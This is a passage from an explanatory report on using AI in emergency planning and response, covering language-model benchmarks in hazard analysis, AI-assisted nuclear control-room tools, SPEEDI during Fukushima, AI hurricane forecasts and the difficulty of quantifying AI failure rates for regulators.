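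A simulator can't catch every error, however. Suppose the exercise continues with a release of radioactive material. An inject reports wind from the west, which would carry the material east, but the model's answer key lists evacuation of the districts west of the plant as the correct response. The plant simulator doesn't calculate what happens in the county, so the run finishes without an error message. Someone has to check the key against a map. Otherwise, the evaluators will mark down the teams that get it right, and those teams may evacuate the wrong side of the plant in a real emergency.

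A simulator also accepts malfunctions with impossible causes. If a pump in the draft fails because its power supply is dead, while three other pumps on the same supply keep running, the simulator may stop the one pump and continue the scenario. Its calculations are reliable only for conditions that its engineers have tested. Outside those conditions, such as in a badly melted core, it may still produce numbers that look normal.

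### How well language models find hazards

The closest measured evidence comes from hazard analysis, where engineers work out what could go wrong in a system, how it would happen and how bad it would be. Scenario writers answer much the same questions. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects several tests of language models on hazard analysis, although the oldest are now mainly of historical interest.

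In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT 78 yes-or-no questions about a water heater. They found something correct and useful in 64 percent of the answers, which is the most quoted number. This figure overstates the model's performance, because an answer counted even if most of it was useless, and 59 percent of the answers contained something wrong. The share of incorrect words rose from 11 percent for the simplest heater to 36 percent for the most complicated, which consisted only of a tank, some valves and a heat exchanger.

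In one case ChatGPT correctly answered that opening the inflow valve too early would not overheat the water, but wrongly explained that the valve has no effect on the temperature. The incoming water can cool the tank. An analyst who copied the explanation into a report might later overlook the danger of the valve closing while the heater is on. Still, Diemert and Weber found that reading the explanations, even bad ones, often gave them new ideas.

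Other early tests used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding commands that are dangerous in certain situations, such as switching on a heater when the tank is empty. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, applied ChatGPT to an automatic emergency brake and an electricity system. They judged it inadequate without human help but thought that it might outperform experts if used carefully. Siddique describes a 2024 study by Charalampidou and colleagues in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 listed. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, still found weaknesses in both ChatGPT and Gemini when used alone.

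Chemical companies often use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team goes through the plant's piping diagram and asks what would happen at each point if there were too much flow, no flow, reverse flow and so on. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave one such diagram to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini. All four produced worksheets that scored above 86 percent for similarity to one prepared by experts, but only 19 to 37 percent of their scenarios were valid.

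An AI-written worksheet can evidently look much like an expert's and still be mostly wrong. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. If its share of valid ones was in the reported range, a reviewer would have to find the 7 to 13 valid ones and discard the rest. The models also relied heavily on procedural safeguards, such as telling an operator to check a gauge, when a relief valve or an automatic shutoff might protect people better. The models were cheap to use, with Llama costing about one cent per worksheet.

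These models were old by late 2026. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The test uses 3,000 cases from real car-safety projects, 1,000 of them held back for the final scoring. In each case, a car unexpectedly produces drive force. The model must describe the resulting danger and judge how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises, and how easily someone could avoid the harm. A fixed table turns these three judgments into a safety rating. The lowest rating requires no special safety measures, and the others run from A to D.

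GPT-5.5 got the best score for the rating, 0.261 out of 1, on a measure that gives rare ratings as much weight as common ones. A short set of hand-written rules got 0.171 and scored higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

In one case, a car was slowing down from 40 kilometres per hour with a pedestrian crossing 33 metres ahead. At that speed the driver has about three seconds, and the experts considered the collision easy to avoid and rated the case B. The model classed the collision as barely avoidable, which raised the rating to D. That mistake only wastes money. Underrating a risk is more worrying, and the models did it much more often when Wu and colleagues asked them to write out their reasoning first. Of the cases that experts had rated A, B or C, the models then classed 41 percent as needing no special measures, up from 15 percent.

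Wu and colleagues conclude that current models are better suited to exploring hazards and helping with documentation than to assessing risk on their own. The models' scores suggest that even exploring hazards needs close supervision. With a few examples in the prompt, every model scored above 0.95 for naming the people at risk. But no model scored above 0.2 for matching the experts' account of how the accident unfolds, partly because the models left out details such as curves, slippery roads and surrounding traffic. This weakness matters because the sequence of events is central to a training scenario. Results for one type of car fault may not carry over to a nuclear plant, however, and newer models may do better.

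### Who should write the first draft

Usually the AI writes a draft and a person reviews it. Siddique thinks these roles should be reversed. He argues that an engineer who starts from the AI's list of hazards will spend most of the time checking its entries and will look less hard for hazards that aren't on it.

He illustrates this with a model in which the engineer alone finds 85 percent of the hazards and the AI alone finds 65 percent. If the AI goes first, he assumes that the engineer is only about a tenth as good as usual at finding the hazards it missed:

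AI first: 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.85 × 0.10 ≈ 0.68

If the engineer goes first, the AI looks for gaps in the engineer's list. Siddique assumes that the list narrows the AI's search and that the engineer rejects some of its good suggestions, so that the AI is about half as useful as it would otherwise be:

engineer first: 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.65 × 0.49 ≈ 0.90

Adding AI therefore makes the analysis either much worse or somewhat better, depending on whether the AI or the engineer goes first. But this result depends on Siddique's values, which he calls illustrative, and nobody has measured the tenth or the half. If reading the AI's list did the engineer no harm, the first formula would give 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.85 ≈ 0.95, and letting the AI go first would be better.

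A stronger reason to let the engineer start is that in the second formula the AI can only add to an existing list, so even a useless AI doesn't make the analysis worse. This protection holds only if the engineer gets as much time as before. Siddique expects managers to shorten the schedule once they have seen an AI produce a draft in minutes, which would also shorten the engineer's own list.

The same order would suit scenario writing. An instructor could first write down what the exercise should teach and what is most likely to go wrong at the plant, then ask the model for complications.

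### FEMA's pilot for local hazard plans

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has tried out generative AI for hazard mitigation plans. These plans describe a community's hazards and set out long-term measures against them, such as raising a road or buying houses that flood repeatedly. Unlike emergency plans, they aren't meant for use during a disaster. Local governments need an approved plan to qualify for certain FEMA grants, and two of those grant programmes allocated over $3 billion in fiscal year 2023. Small towns often have no full-time planner to write one.

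FEMA's *Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities (PARC) Pilot Project* was meant to reduce this burden. Communities in two of the agency's regions, which include New York and Texas, would draft parts of their plans with generative AI that drew on public FEMA documents and existing plans. Local planners would get training in prompting the tools, and people would check the output. FEMA hoped this would give the communities more time to consult residents and choose projects.

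In October 2024 the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, announced that it had "successfully tested" this pilot and two others, according to Washington Technology's *DHS highlights hiring and project milestones on anniversary of Biden's AI order* (2024). FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order*, however, described FEMA as still in a preliminary phase and quoted its finding that improving users' understanding of AI and getting feedback from communities was "an important first step". That finding doesn't show whether the plans were any good, and the department's reported results include no count of hours saved, errors found or plans approved. The department used lessons from the three pilots in a guide for other public bodies, according to Nextgov's *DHS launches new AI playbook for public sector* (2025).

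The grant rules also give towns that need the money an incentive to submit a plan that will pass review, even if it contains errors. A language model working from approved plans will tend to produce something that resembles them, but as the HAZOP worksheets showed, a document can closely resemble good work and still be wrong. A reviewer in a regional office may not know the area well enough to notice, for example, that the draft has a creek flowing in the wrong direction.

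Interest in such tools continues. StateScoop's *Aspen Digital initiative aims to bring practical AI tools to emergency management* describes a project to find existing AI products to help emergency managers with tasks such as disaster planning.

### More scenarios, and the same gaps in all of them

Small agencies probably have the most to gain from exercises run by AI. Full tabletop exercises are rare because they take many people and a lot of preparation. *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain* (2024) proposes a "micro-tabletop", in which one person asks a language model to run a short exercise and pause at each decision. In a small cybersecurity trial, ChatGPT also suggested specific improvements afterwards. A county's only emergency manager could practise this way, which is better than not practising, though it wouldn't test whether the fire service can be reached.

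AI could also help trainers find combinations of failures that nobody has thought of. If a simulator has 50 malfunctions, there are 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible sets of three. A conventional program can list them all, and the simulator can run them overnight or over several weeks. Reading the results is the hard part, because an expert who spent half an hour on each set of three would need 9,800 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

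The 2025 survey of nuclear emergency preparedness describes a way around this for security threats. Physics-based or similar simulations calculate what happens in each scenario, and machine learning then sorts the results and picks out the dangerous patterns. Nuclearn's plans for "high-throughput scenario exploration" sound similar. This division of work is sensible because the AI doesn't have to model any physics. But the experts won't see the scenarios that the software ranks as harmless, just as operators don't see the alarms that a filter has removed. The experts should at least read a random sample of the rejected scenarios.

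Language models may be poor judges of combinations in particular. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave five models sets of indoor sensor readings. When one reading was over its limit, they nearly always recognised it. When several readings were high but each was just under its limit, they rarely warned anyone. In one scenario, carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide, fine dust and solvent-type vapours were each at about 80 percent of their limits. Safety specialists have a rule for combined exposure, which adds up the fractions:

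56/70 + 1,640/2,000 + 44/55 + 810/1,000 ≈ 3.2

A total above 1 is a reason for concern. However, the rule is meant for substances that affect the body in similar ways, and it is doubtful that these four do. Iqbal's scoring was also strict, the models were old or small, and one model, DeepSeek, recommended suitable action fairly often. The test points to a possible weakness but doesn't prove that current models have it. Such a weakness would be a problem in a scenario writer, because serious accidents, like the one at Three Mile Island, often grow out of several faults that would each be manageable alone.

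If many agencies use the same few models, their exercises may all leave out the same kinds of accident. The problem is worse when one agency uses the same model to write its plan and the exercise that tests the plan. A hazard that the model left out of the plan is likely to be missing from the exercise too, a common-cause failure that lets the plan pass. An agency can avoid this by basing some exercises on real accidents elsewhere, or by asking someone who hasn't read the plan to write them.

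An exercise can also fail to reveal an error in a part of the plan it does cover. Suppose an AI-drafted plan allows four hours to evacuate a care home where 40 residents can travel only lying down. The county has eight ambulances, each carrying one such patient, and a round trip takes two hours.

time needed = (40 ÷ 8) × 2 = 10 hours

The plan underestimates how long the evacuation will take, but the yearly tabletop exercise doesn't reveal the error. A player announces after 20 minutes that the ambulances are on their way, which meets the milestone "ambulances dispatched", and everybody passes. The error could stay in the plan until a real evacuation, when some residents would still be waiting six hours after they were scheduled to be safely out.

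A planner could find the mistake in five minutes by doing the division above, if the draft shows the basis for its four-hour figure. A phone call to the ambulance service might reveal a worse problem, such as a hospital across town that plans to use the same eight vehicles. The planners could then arrange for ambulances from neighbouring counties, or decide in advance to shelter these residents in the building until enough transport arrives.

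## AI advice during an emergency

People responding to a reactor leak don't have months to check a plan. Before officials can order an evacuation, specialists have to work out what is wrong with the plant, how much radioactive material is escaping, where the wind will carry it and what doses people will receive. Researchers have built or proposed AI tools for most of these steps. But no power reactor has had a large release since Fukushima in 2011, so the evidence for these tools comes from simulators and laboratory equipment.

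### From plant diagnosis to protective action

The control-room crew diagnoses the plant from its instruments and written procedures. A classifier trained on simulated faults can help by naming, within seconds, the fault that best matches the current readings. A language model can then find the procedure for that fault. But the classifier usually has to choose from a fixed list. If developers trained it on 20 faults and the plant has a 21st, or two faults at once, it may name the wrong one. The language model will then retrieve the wrong procedure, even if its search works correctly.

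Next, specialists estimate how much radioactive material is escaping, called the source term. The NRC uses a conventional program called RASCAL, which calculates the release from conditions that staff enter, such as how long the core has been without water and whether the containment leaks. If the radiation monitors in the plant's exhaust stack still work, staff can use their readings instead. A trained model might produce an estimate faster, but real accidents are so rare that developers would have to train it almost entirely on simulated ones, and it would repeat the simulator's mistakes.

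A dispersion code then calculates how wind, rain and terrain spread the material. This step has attracted a lot of AI research because a neural network can learn to imitate a slow code and run much faster. *A survey on artificial intelligence in nuclear emergency preparedness and response* describes a network by Asahi and colleagues that predicted ground-level concentrations for the next 30 minutes in less than a second. Another, by Filho, predicted where the highest dose rate would move during a simulated severe accident at a Brazilian reactor. The survey also proposes a statistical model that would predict radiation levels around a plant from the weather, the state of the containment and the size of the release, although the size of the release is the input specialists are least likely to have.

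In its simplest form, the dose calculation is

dose at a place = amount released × dose per unit released

where the second term comes from the dispersion code. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a town would receive 20 millisieverts over four days if 1 percent of the reactor's iodine escaped. An AI imitation of the code gives doses that are 10 percent too low. US guidelines call for evacuation or sheltering from about 10 millisieverts over four days, roughly three years of natural background radiation.

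| Share of iodine released | Dose from the conventional code | Dose from the AI imitation | Above 10 millisieverts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 2 | 1.8 | No, in both |
| 1 percent | 20 | 18 | Yes, in both |
| 10 percent | 200 | 180 | Yes, in both |

The AI's error doesn't change the answer in any row, but a tenfold error in the release estimate can. A faster dispersion model therefore doesn't help much if the release estimate is a guess.

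Specialists turn doses into a recommendation by comparing them with the guidelines and considering the roads, the weather and the people who can't easily travel. Software can do some of this, including comparing evacuation with sheltering. But a recommendation to evacuate three districts looks the same on a screen whether the release estimate came from a working monitor or from somebody's assumption. If the tool doesn't show the assumption, its users can't see the number they have most reason to question.

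US plants have a conventional way to avoid much of this uncertainty. If conditions reach a general emergency, the most serious class, the plant immediately recommends protective actions for the nearest area, typically within two miles in every direction and five miles downwind. Staff don't need to estimate the release first, and they can extend the area once they have measurements.

### A procedure assistant tested on a few students

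In modern control rooms, operators click through screens instead of turning switches on a panel, and they can get lost on the way to the right valve. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, describe an assistant for this problem. They built it around a simulator of a Chinese high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. It works in four steps:

1. A classifier reads the plant's data, 33 values in all, and names the event.
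2. A second program takes the matching procedure and links each instruction to the screens and buttons that the operator needs.
3. A computer model of human attention and memory estimates how long the operator will take. Separately, a language model estimates the chance of a mistake under the current conditions.
4. A "safety gate" combines these estimates into a single risk. If the risk is low, the assistant may help the operator move between screens. If it is high, the assistant can only make suggestions, with an explanation of the risk, and the operator has to approve any action.

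The time estimate follows a method from the NRC. It treats the time an operator needs as a lognormal distribution, a bell curve with a long tail on the slow side, with a fixed spread of 0.28. If a task typically takes 10 minutes and the crew has 15, the chance of running out of time is

1 − Φ(ln(15 ÷ 10) ÷ 0.28) ≈ 7 percent

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With 20 minutes available, the chance falls below 1 percent. (The 10, 15 and 20 minutes are invented.)

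The gate does not account for the chance that the classifier is wrong, because both estimates describe only the operator's chance of making a mistake. If the classifier names the wrong event, the assistant may guide the operator through the wrong procedure, and the gate may rate the risk as low because that procedure is short and easy. Xiao and colleagues write that automatic diagnosis eliminates human errors in diagnosing faults manually, but it replaces them with the classifier's errors.

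In a small test, graduate students in nuclear engineering followed reactor shutdown test procedures on the simulator for 20 to 40 minutes each, with a bonus for speed to put them under pressure. The paper gives their number as three in one place and six in another. It reports roughly three hours of data, more than three students could have produced, so six seems more likely. The classifier correctly identified the one event in the test, a generator disconnecting from an electrical supply bar. The predicted times closely matched the students' recorded mouse movements, and the predicted workload agreed with questionnaires they filled in afterwards.

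These results suggest that the model can predict how long a student will take and how hard the work will feel. They don't show that the assistant helps anyone, because they don't compare people working with and without it. They also don't count the bad recommendations that the gate stopped. The test couldn't have shown whether the assistant prevents skipped steps, because the students marked off each step on a card, and that alone eliminated them.

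The language model can also be too slow for an emergency. It takes up to 150 seconds to estimate the chance of a mistake. That is fast enough for a planned shutdown, but after a total loss of feedwater the reactor could trip in 40 seconds.

### A chatbot that reads live sensors

*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model connected to physical equipment. The testbed, at Texas A&M University, has three connected loops of pipes but no nuclear fuel. Four electric heaters with a combined power of 15.7 kilowatts replace the core, and a motor moves a dummy control rod.

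An operator types a question, such as whether it is safe to increase the power. Software reads the temperatures, pressures and flows, calculates a few more values, and writes them all into a description of the testbed's current state. It adds the question and sends everything to GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. The answer appears on a dashboard beside the sensor readings. As with document retrieval, the model still has to interpret what the software gives it correctly.

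The dashboard also shows forecasts from a separate neural network, which Lim and colleagues trained on about an hour of data (3,706 time steps) from the same testbed. It uses the last 30 seconds of readings to predict the next 10 seconds. On data not used in training, its temperature forecasts were typically off by about 1.4 degrees Celsius, which is respectable for such a small training set.

The network did worse when they combined it with a conventional simulation and asked what would happen after a jump in power. It produced the answer in 0.57 seconds, about 600 times faster than the real equipment would have taken to settle. It predicted a heating power of 5,332 watts when the true value was 5,000, an error of under 7 percent. But for electrical power it predicted 1,096 watts when the true value was 1,889, an error of 42 percent. (The testbed doesn't generate electricity, so this value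 comes from an assumed conversion rate.)

Temperature forecasts in the same run were off by about 3 degrees on average. An operator who had learned to trust them would have had no obvious reason to doubt the electrical forecast beside them. Lim and colleagues suggest that operators can learn to compensate for such biases. That may work for a constant bias, but an accident can take the plant into conditions where nobody has measured the bias.

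The accuracy figures above are for the neural network and the simulation, and don't measure how often the language model's advice is right. The system diagram also includes a dashed line showing a path for commands from the language model back to the equipment. If that path were used without a person's approval, the model would have a control role. A conventional controller still handles the basic safety interlocks, which is sensible, and a mistake on a loop of electrically heated water would do little harm anyway.

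### Japan's unused radiation forecasts

During the Fukushima accident in 2011, officials had computer-generated advice, although none of it came from AI. Japan had spent decades developing SPEEDI, a system that forecast how radioactive material would spread from a nuclear plant. A second system was supposed to estimate the size of the release from the plant's data, but the earthquake and the loss of power cut off those data, so the size was unknown.

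Within about two hours of the earthquake, the science ministry had the operators of SPEEDI switch it to emergency mode. The operators had no estimate of the release, so they assumed one becquerel per hour, a tiny amount that served as a unit. The resulting maps could show which way the material would go and which places would get more of it, but not whether anyone would receive a dangerous dose. To calculate that with the formula above, they needed both the dose per unit released, which SPEEDI supplied, and the amount released, which nobody knew.

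The government drew circles around the plant instead.

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March, 21:23 | The government orders evacuation within 3 kilometres. |
| 12 March, 05:44 | It extends the evacuation to 10 kilometres. |
| 12 March, 18:25 | It extends the evacuation to 20 kilometres. |
| 15 March, 11:00 | It tells people between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors. |
| 16 March (Washington time) | The NRC recommends that US citizens within 50 miles leave. |
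| 23 March | The Japanese government publishes its first SPEEDI map. |
| 22 April | It designates further evacuation areas to the north-west, including the village of Iitate. |

The circular evacuation zones did not account for the wind. Thousands of people from the town of Namie had gone to its Tsushima district, about 30 kilometres north-west of the plant. On 15 March, the wind carried a large release towards Tsushima, and rain and snow brought much of it to the ground. Town officials moved people out of the district that day without having seen a SPEEDI map.

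Two official inquiries disagreed about how much the maps would have helped. The government's investigation committee, in its reports of 2011 and 2012, found that even the unit-release maps could have helped towns choose a better direction and time to leave. The independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that, without data on the release, SPEEDI was not accurate enough to be the basis for the first evacuation orders. It also pointed out that the map of 23 March was a reconstruction, not a forecast. Specialists had estimated the release from radiation measurements, so nobody could have had that map when the evacuation began.

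The two findings concern different decisions. The government can't use a map without amounts to decide whether to evacuate to 3 kilometres or 20. But a mayor who has already decided to move people can use it to see that north-west is a bad choice this afternoon. This requires only a decent wind forecast and someone to send the mayor the map.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which Japan created after the accident, decided in 2014 not to use SPEEDI for evacuation decisions. It argued that nobody can reliably predict when a release will happen or how big it will be, and that a wrong forecast could send people into the plume. Under its guidelines, people within about 5 kilometres evacuate once the plant reaches a general emergency. People between about 5 and 30 kilometres away first shelter indoors, then move if measured radiation passes set levels. Some prefectures objected, and in 2016 the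 national government allowed local authorities to use dispersion forecasts on their own responsibility, although the regulator continued to advise against it.

This policy is sound for the first hours, but measurements only show where the material has already landed, so some people will receive a dose before anyone tells them to leave. In 2011, an AI emulator of SPEEDI would have produced the same maps a little sooner, which would not have solved the problem. An AI tool that estimated the release from plant readings would have lost its data, as the conventional system did.

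### The US 50-mile recommendation

The NRC lacked the same data and used assumptions instead. On 16 March 2011 it recommended that US citizens within 50 miles (80 kilometres) of Fukushima Daiichi evacuate, and it published two sets of RASCAL calculations in support, one for a hypothetical single reactor and one for a hypothetical four-reactor site. The calculations used weather data appropriate for the area, but they based the release on what the agency described as hypothetical estimates of fuel damage, containment and other conditions. The projected doses at 50 miles exceeded US guidelines for evacuation.

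The spent fuel at Unit 4 was a major worry. Reactors store used fuel in deep pools of water, and if a pool dries out, the fuel can overheat and release a large amount of radioactive material. On the day of the recommendation, the NRC's chairman told Congress that he believed the Unit 4 pool had no water left. Japanese officials disputed this, and later inspections showed they were right. In a 2016 report, the US National Academies found that water leaking in from the space above the neighbouring reactor had helped keep the fuel covered.

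The resulting advice was far more cautious than Japan's. The 50-mile (80-kilometre) circle included the cities of Fukushima, Koriyama and Iwaki, whereas the Japanese government had evacuated people within 20 kilometres of the plant. The worst contamination outside Japan's zone lay in a strip to the north-west, and most places near the edge of the American circle never needed evacuating. In October 2011 the State Department reduced its recommended evacuation area to roughly the zones that Japan had closed.

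The recommendation was still defensible on the evening the NRC made it. Three reactors were out of control, communication with Japan was poor, and a few thousand Americans could leave fairly easily. Evacuating everyone inside the circle would have meant moving about two million people, many through towns the earthquake had just damaged. Hospital patients had already died during the much smaller Japanese evacuation. A worst-case assumption is cautious only if leaving is nearly harmless, so the RASCAL run could justify advising the Americans to leave but not ordering the whole region to evacuate.

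The NRC also improved RASCAL, and later versions calculate doses to 100 miles and let users combine the releases from several units. Users still have to decide what to assume about a pool's condition when nobody can see into it.

### Hurricane forecasts with a score after every storm

Hurricane forecasting has a big advantage over nuclear emergency response because forecasters find out within days whether they were right. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a forecast every six hours for each storm and issued 240 for the Atlantic in 2025. After the season, it compares each forecast with the storm's actual path and wind speeds. Its public database of official forecast errors goes back to 1970.

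The centre first used AI weather models in live forecasting in 2025. Traditional models solve equations for the movement of air and heat on a supercomputer. AI models run much faster because they learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to lead to the next. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett said the centre tested the models with its partners before using them for any operational decision. He valued them partly because they make different kinds of errors from the traditional models, so forecasters can learn from disagreements between the two.

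*Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the official results. The table shows average errors for the NHC's forecasts and for Google DeepMind's model, the strongest AI model that season. Track errors are in nautical miles (one is 1.85 kilometres), and errors in intensity, the storm's maximum wind speed, are in knots.

| Forecast for | Atlantic, NHC | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, NHC | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
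|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track, 1 day ahead | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| Track, 3 days ahead | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| Track, 5 days ahead | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |
| Intensity, 1 day ahead | 9.3 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| Intensity, 3 days ahead | 14.6 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Intensity, 5 days ahead | 20.4 | 21.9 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

DeepMind's model was better on most track forecasts but not on intensity. The five-day figures come from only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts, many for the same few storms. The comparison also leaves out the first storms of the season because the model was not yet available.

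An easy season flatters everyone, so the NHC also compares each forecast with a simple baseline that uses only the storm's recent movement and the habits of past storms:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

The baseline's three-day forecast error in the Atlantic was 293.5 nautical miles, so the NHC's skill was about 72 percent and DeepMind's was about 77 percent.

Once the model was available, forecasters could look at its output while preparing their own forecasts, so the NHC columns in the table probably reflect some of its skill. The table therefore does not compare AI with unaided people. Forecasters were also improving without the model. Official Atlantic track errors had already fallen to record lows at every forecast period in 2024, according to Cangialosi and Martinez (2025), in *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season*.

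Preliminary, unofficial figures for 2026 are more favourable to the AI. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports calculations by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind's five-day track errors were as much as 30 percent smaller than the NHC's, and its intensity errors were about the same. The best intensity forecasts came from HCCA, an older kind of NHC tool that blends several models and corrects their known biases. The Atlantic had only 10 named storms and one hurricane all season, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so most of the evidence must come from the Pacific.

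The one Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, hit the Florida panhandle on 9 October. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The main traditional models predicted landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. An error of that size matters a great deal to a town that needs a day to evacuate. But this is a single storm, and the analysis comes from HurriLab, a weather technology company that Hogsett founded after leaving the NHC, where he had led the introduction of AI models.

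An AI model can also predict one thing well and another badly. The European forecasting centre's AI model predicted hurricane tracks in 2025 about as well as DeepMind's, but its intensity forecasts were worse than using the averages of past storms because it greatly underestimated how strong storms would become. Local 10 reports that the centre introduced a correction in August 2026 that cut the intensity error by a factor of three in its developers' tests on the 2025 storms, but the correction does not yet cover the sets of forecasts that meteorologists rely on most. Forecasters could discover the problem and work around it because they had a season of storms to compare with the forecasts. Users of a nuclear dose model with a similar fault might not discover it until an accident happened.

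The National Hurricane Center uses its past errors to set the width of the forecast cone on its maps. It builds the cone from circles sized to contain two-thirds of its official forecast errors from the previous five years. For Atlantic storms in 2026, the circle had a radius of 95 nautical miles at three days and 200 at five. Nuclear specialists can test a dispersion code by releasing harmless tracer gases, but there have been far too few real accidents for them to calculate a similar error range for an estimate of a radioactive release.

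### Uncertain inputs, changing advice and who decides

A fast AI dispersion model is probably best used to run many possible releases. If each run takes under a second, specialists could try 1,000 combinations of release and wind in less than 17 minutes. Suppose the district north-west of the plant exceeds 10 millisieverts in 950 of the runs, and the southern one in 40. Officials could then start with the north-west, even though nobody knows the size of the release. But they shouldn't read the 950 as a 95 percent chance, because the specialists chose which releases to include and another team might have chosen differently. DeepMind's model can also generate 1,000 scenarios for a storm, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, but these begin with a storm that satellites and aircraft can observe.

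Frequent updates also cause problems. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error, but its forecasts shifted erratically from run to run. The NHC's forecast moved steadily east, and Franklin thought it settled on the right track sooner. The NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness, because a county can't start and cancel an evacuation every six hours. A radioactive plume can change direction in less than six hours. Emergency planners could decide beforehand how large a change in the forecast justifies a new order, and whether a new forecast can remove districts from an evacuation or only add them.

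Advice also has to reach somebody who is responsible for using it. Early on 12 March 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency sent some SPEEDI results to the prime minister's office, but staff there didn't pass them to the prime minister. On 16 March the science ministry treated SPEEDI as the Nuclear Safety Commission's responsibility, without a clear agreement on the handover. The public didn't see any of the maps for another week, although they had existed throughout.

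Automating the decision would prevent such delays, and the survey suggests partly automating it. A model that detected the signs of a severe accident could automatically declare a general emergency, which would activate protective actions for the public. The model would then no longer be advisory, and a false alarm could make thousands of people evacuate before anyone had checked the plant. Conventional software could apply the written thresholds just as quickly, and engineers could test it in advance.

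Responsibilities are clearer for hurricanes. NHC specialists decide the official forecast, whatever the models show, and state or local officials decide whether to evacuate. Dan Brown, who heads the centre's operations division, told the news agency AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" between forecasts and that specialists use their judgement to blend them. A nuclear emergency plan that includes an AI tool similarly needs to name the person who receives the output and set a deadline for passing it to the official who can give the order.

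## The argument for leaving control to conventional systems

The argument for limiting AI to advice in hazardous plants has four premises:

1. Nobody can yet show how often an AI component will fail.
2. Engineers can test conventional systems and keep them independent of the AI.
3. A person can catch bad advice before acting on it.
4. Plants keep the benefits of AI even if it only gives advice.

If all four hold, a plant that keeps AI out of control loses little and avoids a risk that nobody can measure. The argument works well for protection systems but less well for ordinary process control, where a plant may be able to let AI run equipment while relying on something else for safety.

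### How often an AI component fails

In September 2024 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". They added that this makes it hard to trust AI with a function that must meet a set reliability standard.

Safety engineers want such a number because they design equipment to meet a target failure rate. A widely used international standard requires equipment at the third of its four safety levels to fail less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. According to Bye, nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million, whereas a model that is right 94 percent of the time is wrong 60,000 times in a million.

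Read literally, the regulators' statement is too strong, because researchers do have ways to estimate how often a trained model fails. The simplest counts each test as a success or a failure. If the tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate, then

estimated chance of failure = (failures + 1) ÷ (tests + 2)

so a camera system that misreads a gauge once in 998 tests has an estimated failure rate of 0.2 percent. More tests make the estimate more certain.

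*CUBICS* (2026) describes a method that replaces this single figure with one for each situation, such as different weather or lighting. It then weights each figure by how often the situation is likely to occur. Suppose (these figures are invented) that the camera system misreads 0.1 percent of gauges in normal conditions and 20 percent in smoke, and that the room is smoky for one hour in 1,000:

overall failure rate = 0.999 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 20 ≈ 0.12 percent

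The system misreads one gauge in five during a fire, even though the overall figure looks good. The calculation also leaves out situations the testers didn't think of, such as a dirty lens.

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) includes a trained model's failures in the safety analysis of a whole system, a simulated convoy of automated vehicles that read traffic signs. Such models often fail when the data they receive in service no longer resemble their training data, so the analysis updates its risk estimate while the vehicles are driving. This work is useful, but a simulated convoy is very different from a reactor.

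Nuclear regulators still seem to be working out what evidence they would accept. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK regulator by the safety consultancy Adelard, covers ways of dealing with uncertainty about AI systems. Adelard also drew up a route map for regulating AI in the nuclear sector, which lists research that still needs doing. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* says that three regulators support the project, which looks at AI in nuclear plant operations. According to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, participants saw a lot of value in AI for real-time monitoring but were still finding it hard to justify technically. They also concluded that explainability is not enough for AI uses with serious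 safety consequences.

A more accurate premise is therefore that people can estimate an AI component's failure rate, but apparently not yet well enough to satisfy a nuclear regulator.

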